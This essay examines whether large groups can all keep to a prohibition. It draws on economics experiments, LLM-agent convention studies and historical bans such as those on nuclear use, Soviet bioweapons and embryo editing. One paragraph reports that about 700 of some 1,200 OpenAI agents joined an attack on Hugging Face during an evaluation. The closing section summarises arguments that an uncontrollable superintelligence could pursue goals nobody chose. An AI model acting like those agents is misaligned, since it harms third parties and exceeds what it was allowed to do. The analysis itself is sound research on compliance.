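In an experiment by Gächter and colleagues, the rule was to wait at a red light. With a 90 per cent risk of penalty, a participant who broke the rule would keep at most 2 units on average, while one who waited would keep 8 to 10. Respect for the rule, concern for the charity and self-interest all favoured waiting, yet more than a fifth of participants went through the red light. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some were gambling and that others may have expected people to disobey. They also found that about 6 per cent would break the rule unconditionally, perhaps out of defiance. If 6 per cent of a population is like this, the chance that a random group contains no such person is 48 per cent for a group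 of 12 and 0.2 per cent for a group of 100.

Some of these people might behave differently if a breach did serious harm, since they risked only a little money and a dollar for charity. But the results are evidence against the assumption that everyone will comply once compliance is in their interest.

### Public-goods games

The traffic-light task involves one person at a time. In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by keeping their money.

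In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment in which 44 students played in groups of four. The students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, while about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. At that rate, a random group of four has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one person who gives nothing.

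Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that punishment can greatly increase contributions. Forty people played in fixed groups of four. In the last round without punishment, just over half contributed nothing. When members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, 82.5 per cent contributed everything in the last round. That is a large improvement when the outcome depends on the total contributed, but seven of the 40 still held something back. In a 2002 experiment with 240 students, Fehr and Gächter changed the groups every round, so that nobody could benefit later from having punished a free rider. Even so, 84 per cent punished somebody at least once. People are therefore more willing to pay to punish others than purely selfish players would be.

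In 1994, Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. The larger groups contributed at least as large a share of their money as the smaller ones, contrary to the common belief that cooperation declines with size. But contributions fell well short of the maximum at every size, so an outcome that depended on the lowest contributor would probably have failed in the larger groups.

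### Weakest-link games

Economists have tested that case directly, using a game based on Hirshleifer's work on dykes. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), gives a typical version. Every member of a group privately chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, where a higher number represents more effort. The experimenter announces the lowest number, and each player's earnings in dollars for that round are

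0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Choosing 7 is full compliance, and lower choices are progressively larger breaches. Each player earns $0.90 if all choose 7, and $0.30 if all choose 1. If one player chooses 1 and the others choose 7, that player earns $0.30 and each of the others loses $0.30.

A player in this game gains nothing by letting the others down, unlike a free rider in a public-goods game. If everyone else chooses 7, choosing 6 reduces a player's own earnings by 10 cents. The only good reason to choose a low number is the fear that somebody else will. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only when there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all the others will choose 7. That requires just over 50 per cent confidence in the one other player in a pair, but more than 95 per cent confidence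 in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15, if they choose independently.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the first experiments with this game in 1990. All seven of their groups of 14 to 16 people had fallen to a minimum of 1 after the third round, and none recovered. By contrast, 12 of their 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. Weber combined their results with those of later experimenters to show the lowest choice in the fifth round:

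| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Somebody chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Full compliance falls with group size much faster than the independence formula would predict from the pairs. If 86 per cent of pairs comply fully and each member decides independently, each has about a 93 per cent chance of complying. Groups of three should then succeed 80 per cent of the time and groups of six 64 per cent. But only 18 per cent of groups of three actually succeeded, and none of the groups of six did. Each member's probability of breach evidently rises with group size. A player in a larger group has more people to worry about and knows that they have the same worry. Setting an example is also more likely to raise the minimum in a pair than in a larger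 group.

Weber's own experiments began with five groups of 12 students that played for 12 rounds. In the fourth round, 13 of the 60 students chose 1, 22 chose 4 and three chose 7. The average choice was 3.2, but the minimum was already 1 in four of the five groups. Most of the students in those four groups had chosen a higher number and lost money by doing so. By the end, the minimum was 1 in all five groups.

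According to earlier studies that Weber cites, talking helps small groups coordinate but does not reliably help large ones. A few experimenters improved coordination in groups of seven or eight by changing the incentives. Large groups therefore don't always fail to coordinate, but they usually do when they have to start without any shared experience.

### Growing a group from a reliable core

Many large organisations nevertheless coordinate. Weber suggested that they can because they start small. Two founders can easily learn to rely on each other, and newcomers who know the founders' record have a reason to expect everyone else to be reliable too.

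He based this on a model in which players adjust their behaviour after each round. Ignoring rounding to whole numbers, a player's next choice is

(1 − b) × (own last choice) + b × (last minimum) + error

Here b is between 0 and 1, and the error is random with an average of zero. If one member of a group at 7 drops to 5 and b is 0.5, the others will aim for 6 in the next round. An error in the other direction has no such effect, because one high choice does not raise the minimum. Errors tend to pull large groups down more, because the lowest of many random errors tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. The errors shrink as players gain experience, so a group that starts small can settle before it adds members. Newcomers who don't know the group's history make everyone less certain again.

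To test the model, Weber started 12 groups with two players each and expanded each group to 12 players, nearly always adding one player at a time. In nine groups, newcomers had seen the minimum from every earlier round, while in the other three they had waited in another room and knew nothing about those rounds. Everyone knew the schedule of additions from the start.

Eleven of the 12 pairs reached a minimum of 7 for at least two rounds in a row before they grew, and the other pair reached 6. When the nine groups with informed newcomers first reached 12 members, the minimum was 7 in three groups, 5 in one, 4 in one, 3 in one and 1 in three. No group that began with 12 members had a minimum above 4 in any round, so gradual growth helped.

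Growth failed completely when newcomers did not know the history. All three of these groups had a minimum of 1 by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each group chose a number below 7 on their first turn, so the failure was not due to one unreliable person. By the fourth round with 12 members, 35 of the 36 players were choosing 1. A young civilisation in the zoo hypothesis would be like one of these newcomers, since the zoo's keepers do not tell it about their rule.

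Even the results with informed newcomers suggest that unanimous restraint is hard to reach and sustain. Only three of nine groups reached full size with everyone complying fully, and only one of those three stayed there until the end. In the other two, the lowest choice in the group fell in one of the last two rounds. Weber says that such late declines are common in these games and result from a few players changing their choices, perhaps because they want to do better than the others or expect others to change. A population that wants a rule to last would have to avoid such changes in every round.

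Growth often caused the minimum to fall. Of the 34 falls across the 12 groups, 24 came when a new member joined. In one group, the minimum fell by one whenever the group grew, and several members came to expect this and began to lower their choices in advance.

In another experiment, Weber let one participant act as a manager and decide how fast to expand the group. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them went back to a small group, expanded more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7. They could start again only because a failed round cost each player just a few cents. Most populations also cannot dismiss their members and readmit them one at a time. Gradual growth may help a treaty that begins with a few states, but it is of little use in a population where every member can already break the rule.

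### Minorities that overturn a convention

In the weakest-link game, one member can lower the outcome for everyone, but the others can keep choosing high numbers. A determined minority can also change what the others do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied this in groups of about 20 people, who first established a shared convention. Confederates working for the experimenters then consistently used an alternative, and the experimenters varied the share of confederates from group to group.

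Minorities consistently overturned the convention when they reached a critical size of about 25 per cent of the group, or five members in a group of 20. This is a form of the threshold effect that Granovetter described.

A convention that can withstand four determined opponents in a group of 20 may be strong enough when an outcome requires only a certain number of people to comply. But an outcome that requires everyone to comply would fail long before the convention did, as in Young's model, because a single opponent is enough to prevent it.

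The participants also had no strong reason to prefer one convention to another, since their aim was to match their partners. A majority that strongly preferred its own rule might hold out against a larger minority, while a minority that offered people a way to gain by breaking a burdensome rule might need fewer members to overturn it.

### Populations of AI agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models. Each population usually contained 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In every interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers gave each agent the results of its last five interactions but did not tell it that it belonged to a larger population.

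In all four models tested, every agent in the population came to use the same letter. Three of the models reached this point within about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Once a convention had formed, the agents kept to it indefinitely. Large human groups failed to reach such complete agreement in the weakest-link games.

The main reason is probably that agreement was easy. An agent had nothing to gain by departing from a letter that all the others used, so the result was a convention in Lewis's sense. The agents were also copies that responded to experience in nearly the same way, which is an example of correlated compliance. In one of the models, Llama 3.1, agents that had matched in their first interaction used the same letter again 99.4 per cent of the time, while those that had not matched switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time.

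Common behaviour can also make a whole population switch conventions at once. Ashery and colleagues gave populations a choice of two letters, started them in complete agreement on one, and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the population started with. The lowest figure came from a model tested in populations of 48, where 2 per cent is a single agent. In the Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the less favoured letter collapsed without any committed agents.

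Populations of Llama 3.1 agents came to favour the letter M over Q, which tests of individual agents would not have predicted. An agent with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, and by the third interaction experience had raised this to about 56 per cent. Testing an agent alone could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how likely it is to breach a norm in a group.

Ashery and colleagues also never combined agents based on different models, so their experiment doesn't show what happens in mixed populations. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. An agreement about letters is also very different from a rule that prevents an agent from completing its task.

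An uncontrolled observation from July 2026 comes closer to that situation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Most of the activity came from one model, so nearly identical agents did not all act alike. However, there is no evidence that the other 500 or so held back because of a norm.

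### Stakes, time and numbers

The stakes in the experiments with people were small. In Weber's game, the best and worst shared outcomes differed by only 60 cents per player per round. People might take more care if a breach would flood their homes. But where a breach also brings a private gain, larger stakes can increase the temptation, as they would for a company that expected to earn billions by exceeding a limit. Experiments with such small stakes cannot measure either effect.

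Short experiments also miss rare breaches. Suppose each player breaks a rule once in every 1,000 decisions on average. Twelve people playing 12 rounds make 144 decisions, so they have an 87 per cent chance of finishing without a breach, and an observer might conclude the group is perfectly reliable. If the same people played 1,000 rounds, the chance of no breach would be about six in a million. An experiment with a known last round can also understate compliance, because some players may break a rule near the end that they would have kept in a relationship with no known end.

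Even a very large experiment could not show that a breach probability is low enough for a large population. If n people independently make one decision each and none of them breaks the rule, the highest value of q that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The experiment by Gächter and colleagues had 14,034 participants. If all of them had complied, the upper limit on q, the probability that a person does not comply, would have been 0.021 per cent. At that rate, a population of about 3,200 people acting independently would have an even chance of unanimity, and the experiment could not have shown whether unanimity was likely in a larger population. The weakest-link experiments are much smaller, with no more than 16 people in a group.

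The failures in these experiments are therefore more informative about large groups than the successes. They show that even a few strangers can fail to comply when everyone would benefit if all of them complied. But most of the players could not talk to one another, inspect one another's choices or appeal to an authority, so their failures are weaker evidence about rules that governments negotiate and enforce.

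## The record of human prohibitions

Governments and scientists have set limits on many dangerous activities, and the temptation to break some of these limits has been far stronger than any a laboratory game can offer. The most relevant cases for unanimous restraint are those in which a single breach could do serious harm or set a precedent. In each case, it matters how many actors could have broken the rule, how many did, how anyone found out and what happened next.

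### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nine states could now do so: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. None of them could hide or undo a breach, and one breach might lead to others. Cook (2026) reports in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that analysts think an American nuclear strike on Iran could encourage other nuclear powers to use their weapons and other states to seek them.

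Many people expected the prohibition on using nuclear weapons to be broken long ago. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, who predicted in 1956, as the most senior American officer, that the world would come to accept their use. The novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some were certain to go off within ten years.

The usual explanation for why none did is deterrence, meaning that states hold back because they fear retaliation. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* challenges this with cases in which the opponent could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, in the Gulf War of 1991, in Afghanistan or in Iraq in 2003. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Nuclear weapons also did not deter China from attacking American forces in Korea or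 Argentina from attacking Britain, perhaps because both expected their opponents not to use them.

Tannenwald concludes that a taboo also restrained the nuclear powers. She means a shared belief that using nuclear weapons of any size first is wrong and dangerous. No treaty among the nuclear powers forbids all use, and the United States long resisted such a ban. In her account, the taboo came largely from an international protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. She argues that non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, but she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it, and she partly credits luck.

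Supporters of the deterrence explanation can answer some of her cases. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, explain that a state may fear retaliation by its opponent's nuclear-armed ally, or may not want to set a precedent that others could follow. Surveys have also cast doubt on the taboo. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical nuclear attack on the terrorist group al-Qaeda. They found little sign that moral rules constrained the public, most of whom cared about whether the weapon would work. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment, adding questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against attacking civilians had a significant effect.

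These surveys measure what the public would support, but the norm has to bind the few people who can order an attack. The historical cases are better evidence about leaders. They suggest that something besides fear of immediate retaliation held them back, although a moral rule and a fear of setting a precedent would often lead to the same decision.

The explanations differ over what could weaken restraint. Goddard and Larkin consider accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that would kill fewer civilians. Leaders who think using any nuclear weapon is wrong would still refuse to use these, but those who object only to mass killing, or to the scale of the destruction that would follow, might be willing to.

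Iran's Pickaxe Mountain facility is a recent case in which a nuclear weapon might do something that other weapons cannot. According to Cook, some estimates put the facility's centre 100 metres underground, where even the largest conventional American bombs would struggle to destroy it. The United States did not attack the site in June 2025 or during the months of strikes that began in February 2026. The commentator Tucker Carlson claimed in November, without giving evidence, that a nuclear strike might be days away. Cook describes any such strike as very unlikely.

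### What 520 state-years can show

The nuclear record is long enough for a rough estimate of the breach rate. The totals below count each state from its first test, or from about 1967 for Israel, which has never openly tested a weapon.

| State | Counted from | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 |
| Britain | 1952 | 74 |
| France | 1960 | 66 |
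| China | 1964 | 62 |
| Israel | about 1967 | 59 |
| India | 1974 | 52 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| Total | | 519 |

In roughly 520 state-years after the attacks on Japan, there have been no breaches. The rule of three, used earlier for experiments in which everybody complies, gives an upper limit at the 95 per cent confidence level of

r ≈ 3/520 ≈ 0.6 per cent per state per year

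At that rate, nine states would have had only a 5 per cent chance of going this long without a breach, so a higher rate is hard to reconcile with the record. But at the same rate, 100 such states would commit about 58 breaches in a century (10,000 state-years).

The true rate could be far lower, so the figure of fifty-eight is not a forecast. For 100 states to have an even chance of going a century without a breach, the rate would have to be about 0.007 per cent per state per year. It would take some 43,000 state-years without a breach to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is that low, and nine states would need about 4,800 years to accumulate them.

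The conclusion someone should draw from eight decades of non-use therefore depends heavily on their prior beliefs, and the record cannot settle which prior beliefs are right. Suppose all states share the same annual probability of a breach, and someone initially regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 520 clean state-years, they should give 100 states a 5 per cent chance of getting through a century without a breach. Someone who started from the earlier Beta(0.01, 0.99) distribution, which is concentrated near zero, should give them a 97 per cent chance.

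The calculation also assumes that new nuclear states would resemble the existing ones and face similar situations. The risk could instead depend on the number of pairs of states that might fight, which rises from 36 with nine states to 4,950 with 100. But a taboo or a fear of retaliation that restrained every nuclear state would make their compliance correlated, which would improve the odds that all of them comply.

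A state also contains people who could start a nuclear war without a decision by its leader, and counting the state as one member conceals this risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree.

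The rate at which parties comply with a prohibition can also change, so a period of restraint can be a poor guide to later behaviour. When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany soon bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, but the two countries mostly avoided deliberate attacks on the centres of each other's cities until August 1940, when German crews who had apparently lost their way hit London. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany had begun a bombing campaign against London.

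### States that acquired the bomb

Far more states could have built nuclear weapons than have done so. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and in 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more knew how to build them. The main rule against building them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons until they disarm, and forbids its other members to acquire any.

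India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined in 1991. These five states, none of them among the five the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, are about one in eight of the states with the know-how to build them. Only North Korea was a party to the treaty while working towards a weapon, so counting only breaches by parties would miss the other four states that did what the norm forbids.

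Other parties, including Iraq and Libya, tried to build nuclear weapons and failed. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's secret programme only after the country's defeat in 1991. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, soon after American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying parts for it. Building a bomb takes years and large facilities, which gives others time to find and stop the work, although they failed to stop North Korea.

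The treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear states well below Kennedy's figure. That is a considerable success if the danger rises with each new nuclear state, but a failure if every state had to refrain. Its members also find it increasingly hard to agree on how to respond to breaches. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the collapse of the 2026 review conference mainly to a disputed paragraph about Iran's failure to meet its obligations. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on strengthening the review process. The conference's president calls this third failure to reach consensus "disastrous" in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). These conferences work by consensus, so a state accused of a breach can help to veto the response.

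### The secret Soviet programme

A state can prepare biological weapons in buildings that look like ordinary laboratories or vaccine plants. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling, but has no system of inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft of the convention provided for inspections and a ban on research, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

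Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme in late 1971, while they were negotiating the treaty. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

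One early clue was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the cause was an accident at a military laboratory. Proof of the wider programme came from defectors. The first major defector, according to a presentation by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's four main civilian institutes. He defected in October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for 14 years.

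Exposure did not quickly end the breach. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. The Soviet military also habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

In September 1992 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that banned germ weapons work had continued from 1946 until March of that year (Associated Press, *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, in The Independent). Russia also agreed to open its laboratories to American inspectors in return for access to American ones (Los Angeles Times, *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare*, 1992). The talks on military sites broke down in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that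 three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders. It is still unknown whether the programme ever ended completely, but foreign aid helped convert many of the civilian facilities to legitimate work.

The case also bears on the idea that members comply when they expect others to. From late 1969 American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme it had just ended. A government that believed this would have had less reason to comply. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the false reports did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. If so, better information about American compliance would not have prevented the breach.

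### Rules that scientists set for themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where about 140 participants agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

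Nobody has reported a breach during those seven months. But few laboratories could do the work, perhaps several dozen, and their members knew one another and needed the same journals and funders. They also expected the pause to end soon, which made it a much easier test than a permanent ban would have been. If there were 50 such laboratories, the moratorium provides only 29 laboratory-years of evidence, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the breach rate of about 10 per cent a year.

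The rules that followed did not prevent every breach. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Early the next year, researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule the agency had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the journal *Science* reported the violation that September. No harm followed, and the agency later relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested the early fears were exaggerated.

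Many more people could have violated the norm against heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that can be inherited. By 2018 the editing method CRISPR was cheap and widely available, so hundreds of laboratories and fertility clinics could probably have attempted it. Organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until there was evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year.

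He Jiankui made his announcement after the journalist Antonio Regalado found an entry for the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning but had not made it public. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

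The punishment seems to have worked for a time. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but he held off after the health ministry called this premature. Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth. The norm therefore survived its first breach, although nobody can reverse the changes made to the three children.

Commercial interest returned in 2025, when two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans for research on editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not try to produce a baby unless the method proved safe. American law prevents the drug regulator from considering applications for clinical trials of embryo editing, but a clinic needs only one country to permit the procedure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in places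 such as the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might allow it. The same year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium. The companies' stated plans do not breach the norm, but they show that some people with money regard it as temporary.

### Factories, balloons and radio messages

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, partly because of funds for poorer countries and trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty. Barrett's simplest treaty model omits sanctions of this type. According to official reports, production of CFC-11, one of these chemicals, used to make insulating foam, had practically stopped by 2010.

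In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012. Somebody was probably making the chemical again, but the findings did not show who. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. Chinese authorities carried out inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

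Some factories had therefore not complied with the treaty, even though every state had ratified it. The extra emissions were small compared with the peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. Because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, the treaty could achieve most of its purpose even if some factories violated it. Detection also depended on where monitoring stations happened to be. Few were close enough to other industrial regions to identify a source there, and scientists could not find where the rest of the increase came from.

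Private releases of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere currently pose little danger, but they are a sign of defiance. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons in Mexico without official permission or public consultation. Each contained at most a few grams of the gas, which forms particles that reflect sunlight. He then founded a company, Make Sunsets, to sell "cooling credits". After press reports, Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The company continued in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from it in 2025.

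The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for a year or two, so a few grams have no measurable effect. To cool the planet, a free driver would need a fleet of aircraft and years of flights, which other governments could hardly miss. The balloons show that some people will disregard objections when an act is cheap. They are much weaker evidence about whether a state would begin cooling the planet against the wishes of others.

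Similar objections to sending messages to the stars have had even less effect. After the Arecibo message of 1974, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, protested that it was dangerous to reveal our location. Groups using a transmitter in Crimea sent several more messages between 1999 and 2008, and in 2008 a snack company beamed an advertisement at a star system 42 light years away. In 2015 a group that included Brin and Elon Musk called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message. In 2017 METI International helped to send one from Norway to a planet about 12 light years away.

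Small groups sent signals to possible alien civilisations without asking everyone else, only a few decades after humanity acquired the technology. They announced what they had done, and nobody punished them. They argue that any civilisation able to harm us could detect Earth anyway, but if they are wrong, nobody can recall the signals. This is the closest human parallel to the zoo hypothesis's ban on contact, although people have never widely accepted a rule against transmitting.

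### How the cases compare

| Prohibited act | Actors able to do it | Known breaches | Cost and visibility | Temptation | Can others reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use in war | Nine states | None since 1945 | Costly, unmistakable | Rare but sometimes strong | No |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Perhaps 40 states | Five states outside the exemption | Very costly, hard to hide for long | Strong for threatened states | Sometimes |
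| Biological weapons programmes | Dozens of states | At least one very large programme | Cheaper, easy to hide | Uncertain | Partly |
| Paused DNA experiments | Dozens of laboratories | None in seven months | Cheap, easy to hide | Moderate and brief | Perhaps not |
| Heritable genome editing | Probably hundreds of teams | One team, three children | Fairly cheap, easy to hide | Fame, profit, preventing disease | No |
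| Making CFC-11 | Many factories | Unknown number of factories | Cheap, visible mainly as a total | Steady savings | Slowly |
| Releasing sulphur dioxide | Very many for a balloon, few for real cooling | Several small releases | Cheap if small, conspicuous if large | Low so far | Mostly, in a few years |
| Messages to the stars | Operators of a few dozen large transmitters | A dozen or more | Cheap, usually announced | Curiosity, publicity | No |

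Only the prohibition on nuclear use and the DNA moratorium held without a breach. Both involved few actors, and the moratorium lasted only months. Every rule that covered more actors for years was broken at least once, even where most of those actors disapproved of the breach. The prospect of irreversible harm did not reliably prevent breaches either, since neither He Jiankui nor the people who sent messages could take back what they did.

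Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of the number of actors, cost and visibility, especially because dangerous acts that few actors can carry out also tend to be expensive and conspicuous. Breaches also attract more attention than rules that everybody obeys. But in none of these cases did hundreds of actors who wanted to break the rule, and could have done so cheaply, all obey it for decades.

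### Hidden breaches and absent temptation

Norms can look stronger than they are because people count only the breaches they discover. Anyone who judged the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 by its proven violations would have missed the Soviet programme, one of the largest weapons programmes in the world. Even now, a 900-page history of that programme warns of "large gaps in our understanding" of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The breaches in the other cases came to light through defectors, journalists or well-placed instruments, or because the culprits wanted publicity. A clinic that edited embryos for paying parents would have strong reasons to hide it.

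The size of this bias depends on the chance of detection. If outsiders discover only one breach in ten, the upper limit on the breach rate implied by a clean record is ten times as high. For a rule with 520 clean state-years, the limit rises from 0.6 per cent a year to nearly 6 per cent. This correction matters for laboratories, factories and other places where outsiders rarely look, but not for nuclear attacks, which nobody could conceal.

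The second bias arises when actors comply because they have no wish to do what the norm forbids. A 1977 convention bans the use of earthquakes and other environmental changes as weapons, and no state has broken it by causing an earthquake. This is almost no evidence of the norm's strength, because no state has shown that it could cause an earthquake on demand. The same problem affects much of the nuclear record, since in most of the 520 state-years the state was not fighting a war that a nuclear weapon might have helped it win.

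Leaders sometimes say they have not used nuclear weapons because they did not need to. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran* reports that in August 2026 President Trump called a question about doing so stupid because Iran was already "totally defeated militarily". In November, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Russia had not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine because there had been no "direct necessity", according to Outlook India's *Russia Nuclear Threat*. He also claimed that Russia had a right, and sometimes an obligation, to use them. These statements may be threats or bluster, but neither man gave a norm as his reason for holding back. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that it is dangerous to infer from past non-use that a taboo will prevent nuclear use in future.

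But a lack of temptation can be an effect of the norm. Tannenwald points out that Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons, which they saw as simply the latest military technology, and that nobody there now thinks this way. If changing attitudes removed the desire for the weapons, leaving those countries out of the count would understate the norm's effect. A fair test therefore has to account for why an actor did not want to do the forbidden thing.

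The most informative cases are those in which an actor had a clear motive to break the rule and little fear of retaliation, yet held back. Seven wars fit this description: Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the Gulf War, and the later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. They are good evidence that restraint can survive some temptation, but they are a tiny sample. If each war was an independent test, the absence of a breach in all seven is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a breach probability as high as 35 per cent per war.

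## Whether many AI developers can all keep to a limit

### What a limit would have to achieve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a limit that binds every AI developer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it. Developers train AI systems instead of writing goals into them, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose. If it were far more capable than people, nobody could stop it from pursuing those goals, and its makers would get no second attempt. One developer's caution would not protect anyone if a careless developer went ahead, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the limit has to hold everywhere until somebody learns to build such systems safely.

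Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for less than a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

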